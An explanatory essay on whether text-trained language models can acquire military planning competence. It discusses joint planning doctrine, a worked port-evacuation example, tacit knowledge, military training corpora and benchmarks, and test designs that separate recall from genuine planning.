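# Whether language models trained on text can acquire practical military planning knowledge

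## Military planning and the kinds of knowledge it needs

Large language models learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and use those patterns to generate new text. The collections include a good deal of writing about war, such as published manuals, histories, memoirs, and forum arguments between veterans and hobbyists. They do not include classified plans, apart from any that have leaked, and the models have no first-hand experience of practical tasks such as loading a ship at night.

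Armed forces are nonetheless interested in using these models for planning. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Thom Hawkins, Erin Zaroukian and Adrienne Raglin, who work for the US Army, list faster production of operations orders among the possible uses. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), a test of planning ability, describes mission analysis as a task that people already ask language models to do. Whether a model can plan an operation, rather than write something that looks like a plan, depends on what planning requires.

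### How a staff plans

The commander of a large force does not plan alone. Most of the work falls to a staff, the officers who gather information, prepare options and write plans for the commander. They work from doctrine, the published principles and procedures by which an armed force plans and fights. When the US services operate together, their doctrine prescribes the Joint Planning Process, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out in a manual called Joint Publication 5-0. In its 2020 edition the process has seven steps:

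1. Planning initiation: an order or a warning arrives from a higher headquarters.
2. Mission analysis: the staff reads the situation and states the problem before anyone proposes a solution.
3. Course of action development: the staff works out several candidate ways of carrying out the mission, each detailed enough to compare with the others.
4. Course of action analysis: the staff tests each candidate, usually by talking or playing it through move by move against what an opponent, the weather or bad luck might do.
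5. Course of action comparison: the staff weighs the candidates against criteria such as speed and risk.
6. Course of action approval: the commander chooses one, often with changes.
7. Plan or order development: the staff turns the choice into instructions that subordinate units can follow.

The US Army's counterpart, the Military Decision Making Process, has nearly the same steps and names. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026), writing from South Korea, similarly divide planning into mission analysis and then the development, analysis and decision of courses of action. They place these steps within a longer cycle of planning, preparation, execution and assessment, and add that a staff short of time may have to run phases of the cycle at the same time.

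Military planning happens at three levels. At the tactical level, units plan individual engagements and tasks, such as holding a bridge or loading a ship. At the operational level, a headquarters arranges many such actions into a campaign across a region. At the strategic level, governments and senior commanders decide the campaign's purpose and resources.

### An evacuation from a port

For example, a headquarters orders a force to move 600 civilians out of a port within 24 hours. The force has two ships with 100 seats each, and each ship needs six hours for a round trip to a safe harbour.

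The staff starts with mission analysis, which Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues call the first step in which the staff makes its own judgements. They say it must produce tasks, limits, facts, assumptions, information gaps, risks, and a one-sentence restatement of the mission. The results for the port might look like this.

| Product of mission analysis | In the evacuation |
|---|---|
| Specified task (stated in the order) | Move 600 civilians out of the port |
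| Implied tasks (necessary but unstated) | Gather the civilians, check names, shelter those who wait, refuel the ships, receive people at the far end |
| Essential task (the one that defines success) | Get all 600 away in time |
| Constraint (what the force must do) | Complete the last departure by hour 24 |
| Restraint (what the force must not do) | Put more than 100 passengers on a sailing |
| Facts | Two ships, 100 seats each, six hours per round trip |
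| Assumptions | Both ships are at the pier, fuelled and crewed, at hour 0; the six hours include boarding and landing; the count of 600 is right |
| Information needed | How fast people can reach the pier; how many cannot walk; the weather |
| Risks | A ship breaks down; the crowd panics; the port closes early |
| Restated mission | The force moves 600 civilians from the port by sea within 24 hours to bring them out of danger |

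The plan appears to leave plenty of time. Six hundred people make six loads, three for each ship. The ships leave together at hours 0, 6 and 12, so the port is empty with half the day left. Four sailings each would carry 800 people.

The plan has time to spare only if the second ship is running. A single ship leaving at hours 0, 6, 12 and 18 carries 400 people, and the other 100 would still be on the pier at hour 24, the earliest a fifth load could leave. The assumption about boarding time matters much less. If the six hours cover only the sailing, and boarding and landing take another hour each, the round trip lasts eight hours and the loads leave at hours 1, 9 and 17, which is later but still in time. A staff that worked out boarding times but never asked about the state of the engines would miss the more important assumption.

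The staff then compares courses of action. It could send both ships at once, which finishes at hour 12 but needs 200 people ready at the start. Or it could send the second ship three hours behind the first, with departures at hours 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, so that a single boarding team never handles more than 100 people at a time. Sending both at once is three hours faster on paper, but if the first 200 people take three hours to assemble and the ships wait for them, the joint sailings leave at hours 3, 9 and 15 and the advantage is gone. The choice therefore depends on how quickly people can reach the pier, which the staff had already marked as unknown.

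The commander chooses a plan, and the staff writes an order that sets the sailing times and boarding points and assigns people to check the lists and to decide what to do if a ship does not come back.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues point out that all the later steps in this sequence rest on the mission analysis, so a missed conclusion, or a guess the staff has started to treat as fact, carries through into the final plan. Real cases also involve far more than two ships. They estimate that a planning team needs a week or more to write one mission analysis brief.

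### Four kinds of knowledge

Planning even this small evacuation draws on knowledge of four different kinds: facts, procedures, judgement about a particular situation, and skill in execution.

Facts are the easiest kind of knowledge to describe. Some, such as the depth of a harbour or the usual capacity of a type of ferry, stay the same for years and appear in reference books. Others apply only to a particular operation on a particular day, so nobody could have read them in advance. The staff gets these from a planning packet, the set of orders, intelligence reports and annexes it uses to plan. An officer new to the port learns them by reading the packet, and a language model can learn them the same way.

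Procedures are written methods for recurring tasks, such as the seven steps or the list of what a mission analysis should contain. Much of this material is public. For example, the U.S. Army War College's *AY27 Campaign Planning Handbook* (2026) is a downloadable primer for campaign planners, which its editors offer as a complement to official doctrine.

Planners need judgement about the particular situation as well as knowledge of the procedure. The procedure requires a staff to list its assumptions, but the staff must work out for itself which one will make the plan fail. For example, a plan may assume that 600 people will come to the port, when word could spread and bring 900, more than the ships can lift in four sailings each. The staff won't find the answer in any manual, and the order may not even hint at the question. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues make the same distinction when they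 defend testing models that have already read the doctrine. They argue that a model can know everything a mission analysis should contain and still miss what one packet implies. The US military also makes this distinction, in a notice in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library* that classes joint doctrine as official advice and adds that "the judgment of the commander is paramount in all situations."

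The crews and the boarding team have skill in execution, such as bringing a ship alongside in a crosswind, keeping a frightened queue moving, or noticing that a helmsman is too tired for another trip. Planners need a feel for how long these tasks take and how they go wrong, but they do not need to do them themselves. Hawkins, Zaroukian and Raglin observe that experienced leaders decide partly by intuition developed in the field.

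The four kinds of knowledge mix in practice, so it is hard to say which of them produced a good result. A paper published on DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes how the Army's 9th Infantry Division turned its front line ninety degrees, from west to north, while still fighting in the Second World War. The paper credits combat experience at every level of the division and good planning of the next operation during the current one. It also reports that today's division staffs struggle to fill their planning cells and to understand what each cell is for. Some of this is due to a shortage of people, but the rest suggests that written doctrine is not enough, because these staffs have the manual.

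### Knowing that and knowing how

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the classic account of the difference between knowing that something is the case and knowing how to do something, in a 1945 lecture and then in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). A person can recite the rules of chess and still play badly, while someone who learned by watching games can play well without ever having heard the rules stated.

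Ryle used a regress argument against the view that doing something intelligently means first consulting a rule and then applying it. People can consult a rule well or badly, since they have to pick the relevant one and see how it fits the case. If doing that well required consulting a further rule, the consulting would never end and nobody would act. At some point a person has to be able to do the thing without consulting a rule. For a military staff, this means that a longer manual cannot remove the need for judgement, because somebody still has to see which page applies to a particular port.

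Some philosophers reject the distinction between knowing how and knowing that. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how to ride a bicycle is a case of knowing that something is true, because the rider knows that a particular method is a way to ride. But their account also requires the rider to grasp this fact in a practical manner, as something to do. Asking whether reading can give anyone that practical grasp amounts to asking whether reading can teach know-how, so their argument does little to settle what a model can learn from text.

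A related term, tacit knowledge, comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. It means skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully put into words. For example, a harbour pilot can explain how she judged the current, but a trainee who follows her explanation exactly may still misjudge it.

Knowledge of facts is clearly knowing that. Skill in execution is knowing how, and much of it is tacit. Procedures involve both, since reciting the seven steps is knowing that, while running a staff through them by midnight is knowing how. Judgement is harder to classify. Exercising it is a kind of knowing how, and officers credit it to experience, but it produces sentences, such as "the plan fails if the second ship fails early", and a mission analysis brief consists entirely of sentences. Neither a model's lack of a body or service record nor its ability to write the right sort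 of sentences is therefore enough to settle whether it can have judgement.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which are set more or less at random before training. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model processes text in fragments of words called tokens. At each point, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next token more likely, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

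That procedure does not specify how the function should get better at predicting. For example, a sentence might begin "Two ships with 100 seats each can together carry" and continue with a number. The function can reduce its error by storing the phrase, if it is common, or by developing some internal means of multiplying. An observer cannot tell which it has done from its output on a familiar sentence.

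Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrower body of material. Fine-tuning on conversations between users and a helpful assistant turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The same process could make a model more fluent in military doctrine if the material were army manuals.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or a program that checks a sum. Because the model learns from its own attempts, it can in principle find methods that no one ever wrote down. However, planning is hard to grade, because a program can check whether six loads fit into 24 hours more easily than whether a staff understood its situation. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues stress that operational planning,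 unlike software repair, has no externally verifiable outcome.

Most current models also reason before answering, writing out intermediate steps (six loads, two ships, three sailings each) and drawing the answer from them. The essay by Hawkins, Zaroukian and Raglin seems to date from shortly after OpenAI released its first model built to do this. It illustrates the benefit with an old puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some language models made the same mistake, but less often when prompted to work in steps. A probability can come as close to certainty as anyone needs, so the essay goes too far in claiming that a system built on probabilities cannot reason its way to a single answer. It is sounder in warning that the reasons a model gives when asked to explain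 its answer may not be how it reached that answer.

Which of the four kinds of knowledge can a model bring to a planning packet for an unfamiliar situation if it was trained on public text, with no classified material and no time in the field? Standing facts and written procedures are already text, so the model can have them by recall, which means reproducing facts, procedures or plans that were in the training text. Skill in execution stays largely with the crews, though a planner has to allow for it, and whether writing can convey any of the tacit part is disputed. Most of the uncertainty concerns judgement. A model that has it should show planning competence, which means making sound plans for situations that were not in the training text, such as one involving a port, a crowd and a pair of ships that nobody has written about.

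## What models learn about war from public text

A planner would learn something different from each kind of public writing about war. Doctrine supplies the vocabulary and the steps of planning. Students at staff colleges, where mid-career officers learn to plan, write papers applying doctrine to particular campaigns, and these papers are the nearest thing in public to worked examples. Units write after-action reports on exercises and operations, recording what they intended, what happened and what they would change, though someone has usually chosen what to leave out of the public versions.

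Histories often give both an estimate and the result. In May 1940, British naval planners expected to bring about 45,000 soldiers home from Dunkirk in two days, and ships brought back some 338,000 in nine. A model could learn from many such pairs how far evacuation estimates tend to miss, but the sample would be skewed because historians prefer operations with dramatic outcomes. Memoirs add what the author noticed and feared at the time, embellished by years of retelling. Wargame rules are a stranger source, but they have the advantage of putting numbers on things that a manual may leave at "consider port capacity". Those numbers are still one designer's guesses, and the rules are simplified so that a game can be finished in an evening.

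Forums add corrections from practitioners. Suppose a manual gives a rate at which passengers board a ship. Somebody who has run a pier might reply that the rate holds only if nobody is carrying a child, and somebody else might add that families refuse to board separately, so the count per sailing is wrong. Such informal details rarely get into print. But readers often can't tell which posters have practical experience. Veterans post beside people who know war from games, some contributors exaggerate their own role, and everyone who discusses a lost battle already knows how it ended. Posters also copy wrong figures from thread to thread until they look well established. Arguments about games can include information about real equipment. Players of War Thunder, an online game of tanks and aircraft, have several times posted restricted technical manuals to prove how a vehicle should perform.

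### How much of it reaches a model

Developers seldom publish what their training data contains. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Essential AI, 2025) reports that even the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, rarely disclose it, and that openness is declining. Outsiders therefore have to study public corpora that resemble the private ones.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), one of the first audits of a large web corpus, Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined C4, a cleaned copy of an April 2019 web crawl, with 156 billion tokens from 365 million pages. They were surprised by how much text came from US military websites. Addresses ending in .mil contributed 33.9 million tokens from 58,394 pages, and the British defence ministry's domain added 1.2 million more.

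The text from military sites in C4 would fill roughly three hundred long books, but it makes up only about one token in 4,600. Doctrine must be an even smaller share, because these sites carry base newspapers and recruiting pages as well as manuals. However, these figures leave out writing about war on other sites, including Wikipedia and the news outlets that rank among C4's largest sources.

C4's cleaning rules would also have changed what a model could learn about planning. They delete every line that does not end in punctuation or has fewer than three words. In an order for a port evacuation, they would keep the paragraph explaining the sailings but probably delete the timetable. The rules also delete any page that contains a word from a list of obscenities, so they would probably remove a frank online thread among soldiers.

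The choice of quality filter affects which web text a model learns from. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorts web text by topic and compares an unfiltered corpus with what two common quality filters keep. Social life, perhaps the topic nearest to informal talk, makes up 4.8% of the unfiltered text. It falls to 1.3% under a filter that favours educational pages, but only to 4.4% under one trained partly on posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Two developers who start from the same crawl could therefore end up with very different amounts of informal talk among soldiers.

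Training data also includes books and curated links, in addition to crawled web pages. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists web pages, books, Wikipedia and code as the usual sources, and describes WebText, a corpus of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Users upvote good stories at least as much as accurate ones. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) offers 242 billion tokens from Harvard's library, with classes for military and naval science. The subject headings in the military class are artillery, military engineering, and infantry drill and tactics, which suggests that much of the material is old.

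Public US military doctrine is small compared with the text used to train language models. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026), a project of two South Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems, gathered 8,119 public documents from the US Army, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and defence department, totalling 126 million tokens. Essential AI's corpus has 24 trillion tokens, about 190,000 times as many. Even if every military page in C4 were doctrine, those pages would amount to only about a quarter of the *SALUTE* collection. Part of the reason for this shortfall may be that manuals come as PDF files, which *SALUTE* had to convert before using them.

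A model can learn a subject well even if the subject makes up a small share of public text. Essential AI finds that mathematics is under 0.5% of the crawled web, and developers compensate by searching out mathematical pages and training on them heavily. They could do the same with military doctrine, but no filter can recover material that was never public.

### What never becomes public

Armed forces keep some planning knowledge secret, including the actual range of their sensors, how often their engines actually fail, and the plans themselves. A model can learn the format of an operations order from manuals and training examples, but its training text will include few real orders from recent operations, and even fewer with a record of how those operations went.

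Other gaps have more ordinary causes. Each unit has standing procedures for details such as how to load a ship or who carries the passenger lists. Many of these aren't secret, but nobody has a reason to put them on the web. Failures go unrecorded because people dislike writing them up, or because luck averted them. If the second ship in the port evacuation nearly breaks down but keeps running, the record will describe a smooth operation with time to spare, and a model trained on such records would learn that two ships were enough.

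Recent lessons from war reach US Army doctrine slowly. In Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI*, Richard Creed, who directs the office at Fort Leavenworth that writes the doctrine, describes how the Army handles observations from Ukraine. Specialists who follow the war brief the Army every week, and staff write up the briefings and load the reports into internal databases. Doctrine writers then search those databases with language models. Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, one of the writers, says he may take ten to thirty reports, ask what they have in common, look for matching ideas in existing manuals, draft the passage, and have experts check it.

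A model that learns only from public text gets the manual that comes out of this process and none of the reports behind it. The manual contains what thirty reports had in common. It leaves out the one report that disagreed and most of the circumstances that would help a planner judge whether the lesson applies. It also comes late, because the process has historically taken years, which is why the Army wants the new tools, according to Sampson, a former Army officer who reports for Military Times.

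Errors in text written with the help of models can also end up in the training data of later models. McMahan told Task & Purpose that the error he sees most often is an invented source, such as a nonexistent 1994 article by a Colonel Jones. His office checks for invented sources, but other people who write about war with the same tools may not.

Even soldiers have trouble reaching the closed material. The U.S. Army's *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* (2026) describes lessons as "often locked away in disconnected data silos". VICTOR is meant to combine the doctrine library with soldiers' own experience, and the Army opened it to a first group of testers in August 2026. According to IBTimes UK, soldiers post questions on a forum that works like Reddit, others answer from field experience, and a chatbot called VictorBot writes replies that cite the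 threads. The Army has in effect built a private version of the public military forum, without the games or the outside users. This is fair evidence that its manuals leave out things soldiers want to know.

### Models that see closed material

Press accounts differ on whether VictorBot has learned from this material or only looks things up in it. Semafor's *The US Army is developing its own chatbot* (2026) reports that the Army trained the model on internal information from the wars in Ukraine and Iran. NDTV also describes training, and mentions more than 500 data sources. IBTimes UK's description better fits retrieval, in which a program finds documents relevant to a user's question and gives them to the model without changing it. Training changes the model, so it may learn patterns that no single document contains.

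That distinction has also applied to classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, models could until now read such data but not learn from it. Under the plan, companies such as OpenAI or xAI would train copies of their models in accredited data centres, the Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would need security clearance to see any of it. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* attributes the story to MIT Technology Review and describes the trained models as separate versions for military use. If one of these models planned well, that would not show that it had learned to do so from public text.

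The organisers of a 2025 competition gave contestants 3,257 documents from the French armed forces ministry's website, 2,864 internal ones and 2,847 Wikipedia pages. Rousseau, Perroux and colleagues (2025), in *O_FT@EvalLLM2025*, cut these into 54,865 passages, added 10,910 press articles, and used the material to adapt a small model. About a quarter of the organisers' passages came from a folder of joint-staff doctrine and lessons learned, and about half came from the official bulletin of decrees, decisions and circulars. Adaptation improved the model's knowledge of defence, but much of a defence ministry's internal text is administrative, and access to it would not by itself supply many examples of planning.

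### The argument from tacit knowledge

More documents would not help if the missing knowledge cannot be written down. The case that it can't runs as follows.

1. Skilled people know more than they can put into words.
2. Whatever they cannot put into words never gets into writing.
3. Others acquire it only by practising, or by working beside someone who has it.
4. Good planning depends partly on knowledge of this sort.
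5. A language model trained on text has only the writing.

If all five hold, such a model lacks something that good planning needs.

The opening premise is Polanyi's observation in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people can pick a known face out of a crowd of thousands but cannot say how they do it. Few people dispute this.

The evidence that practice or personal contact is necessary comes mainly from sociologists of science. In the early 1970s Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded from written sources alone. Every laboratory that built a working laser had dealt with people who already had one, and some laboratories failed despite such contact.

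In 1995 Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the same argument about nuclear weapons. The designers they interviewed at US laboratories said they relied on judgement formed over years of work with older colleagues, and that computer simulations did not replace it. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if a whole generation stopped designing and testing, part of the skill would die out and successors would have to reinvent it. They also pointed to how long later programmes took. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain needed more than five years from its decision in 1947 to its first test, over twice as long as Los Alamos took from its opening to its first test. But Britain was also much poorer than the United States, so tacit knowledge can't explain all of the delay.

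One experiment suggests the opposite. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory asked a few newly qualified physicists with no weapons background to design a nuclear weapon from public literature, and its assessors judged the result credible. The physicists only had to produce a design, not build the weapon. A military plan is also a document, so planning seems closer to their task than to building a laser. But the physicists could check their work by calculation, while a military staff can't calculate whether 600 or 900 people will come to the port.

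The most disputable premise is that knowledge people cannot express leaves no trace in writing. A harbour pilot may be unable to explain how to judge the current, but the port's log still records the tide, the ship and how long berthing took. Someone with enough logs could learn which conditions slow berthing without learning how to berth a ship, and a planner mostly needs to know how long berthing will take.

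Models can also infer rules that nobody has told them. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on the written moves of Othello games, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It produced legal moves almost every time, and the researchers could recover the position of the pieces from its internal numbers. Governments already worry about people making similar inferences. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (Caballero and Jenkins, 2024) describes classification by combination, in which individually harmless facts become secret once someone combines them. A Pentagon task force was then studying how language models affect this kind of classification.

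Othello is an easier case than war, though, because the rules never change, the researchers had millions of complete games, and the moves contain everything needed to work out the position. Wars are few, the equipment changes between them, and the records have the gaps already described. The reply therefore works well for quantities that people log repeatedly, such as loading times, fuel use or convoy speed, but badly for rare events with thin or self-serving records, such as what a surprised commander does next.

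Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. The first is tacit only because nobody has bothered, or been allowed, to write it down. Unit procedures are an example, and a model could learn them if it had the documents. The second is in the body, like the feel of a ship's wheel, and planners can leave it to the crew. The third belongs to a community, and newcomers absorb it by living among its members. An example is an officer's sense of what a tired staff will actually do with a twelve-page annex.

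The main dispute is whether text can carry communal knowledge, and Collins supplied some evidence for both sides. He spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves without doing any of their physics. In a test reported in 2006, he and a specialist answered the same written questions, and most of the physicists who judged the answers could not tell which were his. He had learned this much through talk alone, but he was talking with people who corrected him, and a model has no such conversations while it learns to predict text.

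The argument gives a reason to expect that a model trained on text will perform well where written results are plentiful and poorly where they are not. It does not prove that such a model cannot plan.

### How much doctrine models can recall

Tests of recall give much firmer results. One of the fullest comes from EdgeRunner AI, which sells language models that military users can run on their own machines without a network connection. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of gpt-oss-20b fine-tuned on 1.6 million records made from military documents and websites. OpenAI had released gpt-oss-20b, which has about 20 billion parameters, for anyone to modify.

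Other language models generated those records, a very large set of questions and answers about military publications. One model summarised each document, a second used the summary and a passage from the document to write questions with answers, and a third accepted, corrected or discarded each pair.

The company then compared its model with GPT-5, one of the strongest models available at the time, on four test sets of its own. It made three of them with AI assistance, by adapting the pipeline that had produced its training data. These covered combat arms (mostly infantry matters), combat medicine and general military knowledge. The company removed the overlaps it found between these sets and the training data, and three Army officers with more than 45 years of combined service checked the sets. A former Army specialist wrote the fourth set, on cyber operations, from scratch. A language model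 marked each answer correct, partly correct or incorrect against the reference answer.

Both models ran at three levels of reasoning effort, which is how much they write before answering. In the table, a win or loss for EdgeRunner 20B means p is below 0.05, where p is the chance that two equally good models would show a gap at least that large.

| Test set | Questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
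|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms | 180 | tie (p = 0.752) | tie (p = 0.102) | win (p = 0.023) |
| Combat medic | 446 | tie (p = 0.574) | tie (p = 0.082) | loss (p = 0.002) |
| Cyber operations | 142 | tie (p = 0.512) | tie (p = 0.420) | tie (p = 0.805) |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | loss (p = 0.002) | win (p = 0.003) | win (p = 0.005) |

That makes three wins, two losses and seven ties. FitzGerald and colleagues summarise this as parity, but failing to find a difference does not show that two models are equal. On the cyber questions at medium effort, for example, their model made about 39% more errors than GPT-5, with a standard error of 56 points. This counts as a tie because 142 questions are too few to settle the comparison. With twelve comparisons, some differences could also appear significant by chance. A strict correction for this, which requires a p below about 0.004,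 would leave one win and both losses.

The general knowledge set is large enough to take more seriously. On it, the small model made 5.4% fewer errors than GPT-5 at medium effort. The company publishes errors only relative to GPT-5's, so outsiders can't tell how many questions that represents. The advantage would be 27 questions if GPT-5 got 500 of the 5,000 wrong, and 108 if it got 2,000 wrong. The company also withholds the questions, citing national security, though US service members and civil servants may ask to audit them. It is therefore evaluating a product it sells with tests it wrote. Even so, it published the comparisons its model lost, and its main finding, that a model small enough for a good laptop can learn a lot of doctrine, is plausible.

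The team also tried adding reasoning to the training records. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote out the steps leading to each answer, and EdgeRunner trained on those steps as well. FitzGerald and colleagues write that this made results worse in all cases, but in the matched pair of runs at the settings closest to the final model's, errors rose in nine of the twelve comparisons and fell in three, each time by less than the margin of error in those three. They attribute the worse results to the project's aim of putting knowledge into the model, for which they say the plainest records work best. That fits a test of recall, since reasoning steps do little to help someone remember what a manual says. It is also possible that the synthetic steps were poor.

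The published sample questions support the first reading. One is about the steps a medic should take against disease, according to an Army field sanitation manual. The reference answer is to assess the environment, apply the unit's sanitation measures, coordinate with the sanitation team and advise on prevention. A medic could give this answer from the manual without having seen the camp.

Researchers have built several other question sets. In 2023, Thom Hawkins helped produce MilGLUE, an early set of military language tasks. He also co-wrote the Modern War Institute essay on language models in planning. JointStaffBench, from 2025, tests knowledge of joint publications, but civilians cannot see the whole benchmark. Two sets from 2026 come with more detail.

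For SALUTE, Park and colleagues kept 1,200 passages of doctrine and defence news out of training and had models write questions from them. After filtering, 973 multiple-choice and 2,638 open-ended questions remained. GPT-5 answered 92.2% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while guessing among the four options would give 25%. A general model with 8 billion parameters scored 72.0% without special military training and 86.0% after training on the military material.

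SALUTE's figure for GPT-5 is probably somewhat high, because GPT-5 was also used to remove questions whose answer key it marked as wrong. Questions on which it disagreed with the key were therefore less likely to remain. The small model's gain is easier to trust, because the team removed near-duplicate passages and withheld the ones the questions were based on. The model must have answered partly from related passages rather than just repeating a memorised page, though the questions were still about doctrine and news.

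GPT-5 did less well when it had to write the answer itself. A model judge gave its open-ended answers an average of 72.3 out of 100, with the lowest mark, 65.2, for completeness. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but a gap in this direction makes sense because recognising the right option is easier than remembering everything that belongs in an answer. A military staff starting mission analysis has to do the remembering, since it has no options to choose from.

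In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues at Virginia Tech (2026) wrote 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics, and gave them to 21 models without asking the models to reason first. Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o scored highest, at 95.4%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, scored 89.6%. Few people would trust GPT-3.5 Turbo to plan an operation nearly as well as its successors, so the small gap suggests that the test is too easy to separate stronger models from weaker ones.

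The answers to some of the questions are also easy to guess. One question is about what limits an attack that is expected to kill civilians. One of its three options forbids any civilian deaths, whatever the military gain, and another permits the attack without restriction. A good test-taker with no legal training would pick the remaining option, which is moderate, qualified and correct.

### What a high score leaves unshown

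In all these tests, the examiner has already found the relevant rule. An examiner who asks about the difference between a constraint and a restraint has shown the model that this difference matters. A planning packet contains no such hint. The deadline for the last sailing may be in one annex and the limit on passengers in another, and the fact that decides the plan may be in neither annex.

The questions also come one at a time, whereas the parts of a plan depend on each other. If a plan rested on 20 facts, and a model had a 95% chance of getting each one right independently of the others, it would get all 20 right only about 36% of the time. This is only a rough estimate, because real errors tend to cluster and a staff would catch some of them. Even so, a model that scores very well on separate questions could produce a plan that fails.

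The answer keys mostly come from the manuals, so where units in the field have found a manual out of date, a model is still marked correct for agreeing with it and wrong for giving the newer lesson. Because the manuals are public, the model may also have seen the exact answers in training.

None of the sample questions these teams have published requires the model to identify what is missing from a folder of orders. A model could score well on all of them and still fail to check whether the second ship in the port evacuation is in working order.

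## Tests that separate planning from recall

Questions about doctrine may test only recall, so an examiner can ask a model for a whole plan instead. But a well-written plan is weak evidence of planning competence, because a model can fill in the standard format of an operations order from memory. Its plan for a port evacuation could cover medical support, radio channels and passenger lists, and still depend on a ship that is out of service.

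Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, distinguish knowing about planning (which actions exist, what each one requires, what people usually do) from combining actions into a plan in which no step interferes with another. They argue that many papers claiming that models could plan had shown only the first ability. The difference is easy to miss when nobody intends to carry out the plan. They mention the many travel guides, mostly written by language models, that buyers mistook for usable plans.

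Historical cases are also risky because a model may recognise them even without names. An examiner could take the names out of Dunkirk, but an army with its back to the sea, a narrow channel and a fleet of small private boats would still identify it. A model trained on histories of the battle could then repeat a decision they record as successful. The nearest measurement of this comes from puzzles such as the box-pushing game Sokoban, which has far less distinctive detail than a battle. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, replaced every name in eight kinds of planning problem with random strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it still consistently recognised four of the eight, including Sokoban, from their structure.

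Graders also tend to reward polish, because they can check a plan's tone and layout in a minute but may need an hour to check its timetable. A longer plan also has more chances to mention whatever the grader is looking for. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues capped the length of the briefs in *MA-Bench* partly because scores followed length much more closely without a cap.

### Ways to rule out recall

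The most familiar worry about any test is contamination, which means that test questions or answers appear in a model's training data. Contamination comes in degrees, since the training data may contain the test itself, a forum thread discussing it, or thousands of problems of the same type. Removing exact copies of the test leaves the threads and similar problems in place.

Examiners have several ways to guard against recall and the weaknesses of graders. Some depend on the training cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends.

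| Device | What it rules out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished scenarios | Recall of the test itself | Recall of similar cases |
| Events after the training cutoff | Recall of what happened | Likeness to older events; the next model may have read about them |
| Altered facts | Reciting the usual answer to a familiar case | The altered case may simply be harder |
| Disguised vocabulary | Reliance on familiar words | The structure may still be recognisable, and odd words are harder to read |
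| Withheld answer documents | Copying conclusions out of the packet | Conclusions that a model recalls from similar cases |
| Hidden contradictions | Summarising each document without comparing them | A model that flags everything looks alert unless false alarms cost marks |
| Blind expert grading | Prejudice for or against machines | Style may reveal the writer, and polish still impresses |
| A human baseline | Mistaking an easy test for a good model, or a hard test for a poor one | Results depend on who the people are and how long they have |
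| An opponent who adapts | Plans that work only if nobody reacts | Results depend on the opponent's skill and the rules of the game |

Test material is hard to keep secret. *MA-Bench* used unpublished packets, withheld the documents that a staff would write after its mission analysis, and left in inconsistent figures. The team then released all of this material to let others check the work, so later models may train on it.

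An event after the model's training cutoff shows how a plan turned out, but only the plan that people used. If a model proposes a different plan, nobody can know how it would have gone. Graders can often guess which plan came from a machine, so putting every plan into the same template at the same length helps keep the grading blind.

A model's score of 60% means little without a trained officer's score on the same packet in the same time. A different kind of trial, which compares people who work with a model to people who work without one, measures whether the model helps them.

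An adaptive opponent takes the most resources of the methods listed and most closely resembles war. Even the evacuation could use a mild version, in which an umpire plays the crowd. If the plan opens a single boarding point, the umpire sends everybody there at once, and the planner has to respond.

### The same port with one fact changed

Altering facts takes less work. In the original version of the port evacuation, the port stays open for 24 hours, long enough for eight loads and 800 people, so a plan to move 600 succeeds. The altered version closes the port after 12 hours and changes nothing else in the packet. Both ships leave at hours 0 and 6 and return at hour 12, when the port is closed. They have carried 400 people in four loads, so the same plan fails and leaves 200 on the pier.

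A model that is reciting will produce much the same timetable both times. A competent planner will report that two ships are not enough and ask for a later closing time, a road out, or a third ship, which could carry exactly the remaining 200.

The examiner should also include changes that make no difference. If the port closes after 18 hours, the plan still works because six loads have left by hour 12. Without such cases, a model could do well by saying the plan fails whenever the deadline moves.

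To keep the scoring simple, suppose an examiner writes 100 pairs in which the plan works in the original version and fails in the altered one. The model must say whether the plan works in each version. The results below are invented.

| | Original right | Altered right | Drop | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 40 | 48 |
| Model B | 72 | 68 | 4 | 65 |
| Always answers "it works" | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
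| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 0 | about 25 |

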